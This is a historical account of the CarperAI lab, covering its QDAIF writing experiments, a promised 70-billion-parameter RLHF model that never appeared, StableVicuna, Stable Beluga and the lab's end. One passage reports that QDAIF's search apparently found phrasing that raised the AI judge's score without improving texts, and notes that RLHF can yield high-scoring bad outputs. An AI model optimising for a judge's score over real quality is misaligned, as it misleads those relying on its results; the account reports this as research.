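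The first version of the QDAIF paper lists Bradley at EleutherAI and Cambridge and does not name CarperAI. A later version adds CarperAI. Both list Lehman at Stochastic Labs. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. On this evidence, CarperAI contributed the software and some of the leadership, but Aleph Alpha did most of the experimental work.

### How QDAIF works and what it achieved

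One task was to write opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food. The search started from three handwritten examples, one positive, one neutral and one negative, and produced new opinions by crossover. A second language model then judged whether each was a good text on the requested topic, "yes" or "no", and whether it was "positive" or "negative". The software used the probability of each answer. A more probable "yes" gave a higher quality score, and the balance between "positive" and "negative" determined which of 20 cells the text was placed in.

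Another task was to write stories about a spy and a politician. The search sorted these from romance to horror, from happy to tragic endings, or on both scales at once. Bradley and colleagues compared QDAIF with four simpler methods:

- a fixed prompt containing the three examples
- the same prompt with the examples shuffled
- a random search that drew its examples from a growing pool of everything written so far
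- a search that kept the 100 best texts, however similar they were

Each method ran for 2,000 steps, five times per task, and QDAIF had the highest average QD score throughout. In a 2023 workshop abstract, Bradley and co-authors make the more cautious claim of better coverage in "all but one" writing domain.

These scores favour QDAIF because they come from the same AI judge that guided its search, so the human study is a fairer test. Six people, all authors or their colleagues, read texts without being told which method produced them. Two people read each text, rated its quality from 1 to 5 and chose a category, such as romance, horror or neither. A method gets a higher human QD score, shown in the table below, for good texts in each category that the readers recognised.

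| Method | Human QD score | Average quality rating | AI and human agreement on category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |
| Quality-only search | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |

QDAIF's clear lead over the fixed prompt almost disappeared when people judged the texts, and they rated the fixed prompt's texts higher on average. There were only about 15 texts per method, too few to show which method is better.

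In the poetry experiments, GPT-4 rewrote existing poems in a new genre and tone, rated each from 1 to 10, and sorted them into 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones. After 200 steps, QDAIF reached a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250. Asking GPT-4 for 200 poems with no guidance gave a score of 76, and repeatedly rewriting a single starting poem gave 99.

QDAIF still left some cells empty, including some for limericks, so the team tried naming a random genre and tone in each rewriting request. This version did about as well as asking GPT-4 for a new poem in a random genre and tone, so users who already know which categories they want may not need an evolutionary search. However, rewriting lets a new poem keep images and ideas from an earlier one, which may matter to a writer.

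### Where the judge and the readers disagreed

The AI judge put a text in the same category as a given reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same non-neutral category, the judge agreed with them 95% of the time.

Its quality scores were less dependable. They generally rose with the readers' ratings, but not between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspected that the search had found phrasing that raised the score without improving the text.

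The AI-based and human scores also diverged in other tests. When the search started from the model's own texts instead of handwritten examples, the AI-based QD score changed little, but the human QD score fell from 0.772 to 0.383. When the team replaced the 13-billion-parameter writing model with a 70-billion-parameter one for the genre stories, readers' average rating rose from 3.43 to 4.03, while the AI-based QD score fell. That score also counts variety, so the AI judge did not necessarily rate the stories lower. Still, choosing between the models by this score would have favored the smaller one, whose stories readers rated lower.

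The team also gave the judge examples of correct answers about genre. With eight examples, readers rated the resulting stories higher, but their agreement with the judge on genre dropped from 80% to 57%.

QDAIF also varies only what its user tells it to vary. When the team asked for stories ranging from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many were mainly about the hero, with little about how the two characters dealt with each other. Bradley and colleagues suggested that a language model could propose new scales during the search. As a first step, they added a second scale themselves halfway through, and the final score was close to that of a search that had used both scales from the start.

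Like RLHF, QDAIF uses a trained model to judge quality. A single reward model tends to favour what people like on average, but QDAIF compares texts only within a cell, so it doesn't rank a tragic story against a happy one. Both methods can produce texts that score highly without being good, as had happened with CARP. Bradley and colleagues suggested using several different judges, or using RLHF to train a judge that could recognise such texts.

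Lehman, Zhang and Clune also worked on *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which was not a CarperAI paper. It describes a search method that learns from people's judgments which differences matter. The method did about as well as a search with measures designed by hand.

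## The open model CarperAI promised, the models it released, and the end of the lab

In October 2022, CarperAI promised a large open model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Habib said it would have 70 billion parameters and expected it to be the first open-source model trained this way.

### The plan

CarperAI divided the work among five partners. EleutherAI and Multi, a business-automation start-up, would train the model. Scale AI and Humanloop, a specialist in adapting models to feedback, would help collect new preference data. Hugging Face would host the model and work on demonstrations and evaluation tools. Habib described CarperAI as training the model itself and did not mention EleutherAI or Multi. Neither post included a promise to publish the preference data.

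Both posts said that the training data would be "chinchilla-optimal" or used the term for the model itself. The name comes from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022 to show that most large models of the time had read too little text for their size. For a fixed amount of computation, DeepMind found that the best balance was about 20 training tokens per parameter. For CarperAI's model, that meant:

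70 billion parameters × 20 tokens per parameter = 1.4 trillion tokens

On 10 October 2022, shortly before the announcement, CarperAI opened a public repository for research questions about the project, which it called "BigModelName". Several questions were about choices OpenAI had made for InstructGPT but not fully explained. During PPO, for example, OpenAI had mixed in ordinary next-word training, weighted by a factor of 27.8, to protect the model's general abilities. CarperAI wanted to know why OpenAI chose that number and whether people preferred the resulting model. It also asked how much supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers mattered. Ecosyste.ms lists 25 open issues in the repository and dates its last change to 8 November 2022.

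CarperAI was also building CHEESE (Coadaptive Harness for Effective Evaluation, Steering, & Enhancement), a tool for collecting human feedback. Most annotation tools store people's judgments for later use. According to CHEESE's *FAQ*, this one could also pass them to a model during training, and its developers hoped to add a second model to help the human labeller. CarperAI (2022) released version 0.1 on 16 December, with example tasks that included rating music and choosing the better of two images. The release notes list no task for comparing answers to instructions, which the planned model needed. The code last changed on 1 March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms.

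### What came of it

The 70-billion-parameter model never appeared. CarperAI's Hugging Face page lists 14 models and seven datasets, and the promised model is not among them. Two of the datasets hold human preferences, but both come from existing collections. One contains OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and the other is a version of Pick-a-Pic, which records preferences between images. CarperAI and its partners do not appear to have explained why they did not finish the model.

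Some of the preparation probably went into Stability's own language models. Between December 2022 and March 2023, CarperAI uploaded drafts of "Pile v2", an enlarged version of the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of training text. In April 2023, Stability AI released the first Stable LM models, trained on a new dataset of 1.5 trillion tokens that built on the Pile. That was just enough data to train a chinchilla-optimal model of 70 billion parameters. Stability later named Pile v2 as a source of the dataset's web text.

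The first Stable LM models had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Stability AI's *StableLM* (2023) listed versions with 15, 30 and 65 billion as "in progress" and one with 175 billion as "planned". Stability also said it would start a crowd-sourced RLHF programme and work with Open Assistant, a volunteer project, on an open dataset for assistants. The 65-billion model would have come close to what CarperAI had promised, but a later version of the page, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *StableLM*, no longer lists the larger sizes.

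The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 800 billion tokens, so CarperAI's planned model would have needed about 17.5 times as much computation. The smaller model's results also gave little reason to think the data was good. It averaged 44.6% on ten benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. In August 2023 Stability released a second version that averaged 58.5%. Stability had also changed the model's design, but it attributed most of the improvement to better data, including different web text in place of the Pile v2 material.

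### StableVicuna

CarperAI came closest to its promise with StableVicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, released on 28 April 2023. Duy Phung of CarperAI led the training. The team started with Vicuna, which university researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. CarperAI then put Vicuna through all three stages of RLHF.

Stability AI listed the datasets in its announcement:

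| Stage | Dataset | Size | Source of the answers or preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | OpenAssistant Conversations | 161,443 messages | Volunteers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT4All | 437,605 prompts with responses | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Alpaca | 52,000 instructions with responses | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 |
| Reward model | OpenAssistant Conversations | 7,213 preferences | Volunteers |
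| Reward model | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 160,800 preferences | Anthropic's labellers |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 348,718 preferences | Votes by Reddit users |

OpenAI's models generated the responses in two of the three fine-tuning datasets. If CarperAI used all three in full and each message counts as one example, about three-quarters of the examples came from those two. CarperAI's model card for *StableVicuna-13B* attributes the GPT4All responses to GPT-4, probably by mistake, since the GPT4All report that the card cites has GPT-3.5 Turbo in its title.

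This dependence on OpenAI was common in open models at the time. Castricato told Interconnects that a team at Stability put a line before each test question saying that the model was an AI agent trained by OpenAI, and the scores improved. He recalled that the model was Stable LM. In the same conversation, Lambert accepted that training on OpenAI's outputs raises benchmark scores, but said that people should keep trying to build models without those outputs.

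The preference data came from people, but CarperAI had collected none of it. About two-thirds of the preferences were Reddit votes, and OpenAssistant supplied just over 1%. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers had compared responses from the models that OpenAI was training. StableVicuna's reward model had instead learned from responses written by other models and by people on Reddit, so it may have been less reliable at judging StableVicuna's own responses. Scale AI and Humanloop were supposed to provide new comparisons for the larger model, which would have avoided this problem.

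Such data is still hard to get. Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. OpenAssistant seems close to an exception, but its 7,213 preferences are far fewer than Castricato and his co-authors thought a typical reward model needs.

For the PPO stage, CarperAI generated 128 responses at a time and trained on each batch four times. The KL penalty began at 0.1, twenty times the value in the lab's summarisation experiments, and the software adjusted it to keep the model near a set distance from its starting point. The model card gives these settings but omits the learning rate and number of training steps, so another team could not repeat the run exactly.

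Stability's announcement included a chart comparing StableVicuna's benchmark results with those of other chatbots of similar size. The model card gives no scores. It also does not compare the finished model with the supervised model that PPO started from, so users can't tell how much of the chatbot's ability came from RLHF and how much came from Vicuna and the extra fine-tuning.

There was even less evidence about safety, despite CarperAI's earlier claims for RLHF. The model card says that the team had "not performed any studies" of how the training affected the model's behaviour and toxicity. It also warns users not to treat the chatbot's answers as a source of truth.

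Stability promised to improve StableVicuna over the following weeks and to release a chat interface and a Discord bot. The last changes recorded in CarperAI's *stable-vicuna-13b-delta* (2023), the change history for the model's files, are small edits to text-processing settings on 19 May, three weeks after the release.

### Was it the first, and was it open source?

In its headline, Stability called StableVicuna the "World's First Open Source RLHF LLM Chatbot", but in the text it claimed only that the model was the first large-scale one. Earlier that month, Hugging Face had released StackLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that it had trained with RLHF to answer questions from the Stack Exchange websites. StableVicuna was therefore not the first downloadable RLHF model that could answer questions, but it was nearly twice as large as StackLLaMA and meant for general conversation, so it may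 have been the first of its kind at that size.

Calling StableVicuna "open source" is harder to defend. Meta's licence for LLaMA allowed only non-commercial use and did not let CarperAI pass on the original parameters. CarperAI therefore released a weight delta, the difference between StableVicuna's parameters and LLaMA's. If a parameter is 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in StableVicuna, the delta file contains 0.03. Users had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's parameters and then run a script that added the delta to them. CarperAI's licence for the delta also prohibited commercial use, whereas the usual definition of open-source software requires permission to use it for any purpose.

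The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* lists further gaps. Meta had not disclosed LLaMA's training data, and CarperAI published no paper on StableVicuna and no training code, only the script for applying the delta. The entry slightly understates how much code was available, since trlX was public and the model card links to the part that ran PPO. But trlX is a general tool, and a researcher would still need the scripts and settings for this run.

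Many other chatbots of the period had the same problems. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) surveyed 15 projects that presented themselves as open alternatives. Many had inherited undocumented data from the models they built on, at most half shared their data from the reinforcement learning stage, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. The survey ranked OpenAssistant and a model from the BigScience collaboration highest. It also found licence conflicts, such as models that allowed commercial use despite training on data that prohibited it. CarperAI avoided that conflict by restricting StableVicuna to non-commercial use.

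Liesenfeld and colleagues nonetheless considered every project in their survey much more open than ChatGPT. StableVicuna was likewise more open than InstructGPT, since a researcher with access to LLaMA could run it on their own machine, inspect its parameters and train it further. But a start-up could not build a product on it, although CarperAI had said its open model would serve start-ups, among others. Stability later described the model more modestly in the Stable LM repository, as "our attempt" at an open-source RLHF chatbot.

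### Stable Beluga

In July 2023, Stability and CarperAI released two much larger models called FreeWilly, which they soon renamed Stable Beluga. The first was based on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and the second on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. M12, Microsoft's venture fund, credits Castricato with shipping the second.

Stable Beluga 2 was as large as the model CarperAI had promised, but Meta had done the pretraining, and the team then used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or PPO. The synthetic training examples followed the approach of Orca, a Microsoft project in which a smaller model learned from detailed explanations written by OpenAI's models. The model's first licence again excluded commercial use.

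A lab formed around RLHF had thus released its largest model without it. This was probably a practical choice, since supervised fine-tuning needed no new human labels and PPO was hard to run at this size. CarperAI seems to have kept working with human preferences. The newest model on its Hugging Face page, from September 2023, is a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its name refers to PickScore, a model that predicts which of two images people will prefer, so CarperAI had probably trained the generator to score well on it.

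### The end of the lab

Castricato left Stability in the summer of 2023 and returned to EleutherAI as a researcher. He told Interconnects that he missed being an engineer and writing code all day. His work there followed the field's move from PPO to DPO. He argued that this change called for different preference data, because PPO needs data that can train a good reward model, while DPO needs data that shows the language model directly which response is better.

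Others left or moved to different projects. In early 2024, Castricato thought Alex Havrilla was working with Meta, or had at least interned there. Phung, Jonathan Tow and Maksym Zhuravinskyi, three of trlX's main developers, were still contributing to Stability's language models around then and co-wrote the company's report on Stable LM 2.

CarperAI's output declined over the same period. Development of trlX stopped a few months after the image model appeared. The only later activity on the lab's Hugging Face page is an update to its largest diff model in December 2024.

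Stability was in serious trouble of its own by late 2023. Its expenses were well above its revenue, and SiliconANGLE (2024) cites a November 2023 report that it was spending $8 million a month on operations. Relations with its largest investors worsened during 2023, and one of them, Coatue Management, called for the chief executive, Emad Mostaque, to step down. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reported that the company explored a sale that autumn and lost a series of senior staff. Mostaque resigned in March 2024.

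There is only indirect evidence that these troubles ended CarperAI. The most relevant account is *Leaving Stability* by Paul Scotti, who led Stability's research on AI and neuroscience. He recalled that the company had given free computing power to volunteers in several open research groups, including CarperAI and EleutherAI. Their projects brought in no direct revenue, and Stability eventually shut down the cluster they used, which Scotti thought was perhaps the right decision for the business. He did not say when the shutdown happened or that it ended CarperAI, and Castricato gave a personal reason for leaving. Losing the free computing power would have made it harder for volunteers to continue, but the lab may already have lost its founder by then.

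Castricato's next company, Synth Labs, began as a project at EleutherAI. Its founders, according to Fortune (2024), were Castricato, Nathan Lile and Francis deSouza, former chief executive of the biotechnology company Illumina. Lile had been chief of staff at Stability. M12 co-led the first investment round in March 2024. In an interview in *Founders Feature* (McNulty, 2024), Lile said that expertise in training models after pretraining had been concentrated in a few large laboratories, and that Synth Labs wanted to build the leading open research lab for it. CarperAI had started from much the same complaint, but Synth Labs also had a commercial product, a platform that lets companies adapt models to their own rules and check each step of the process.
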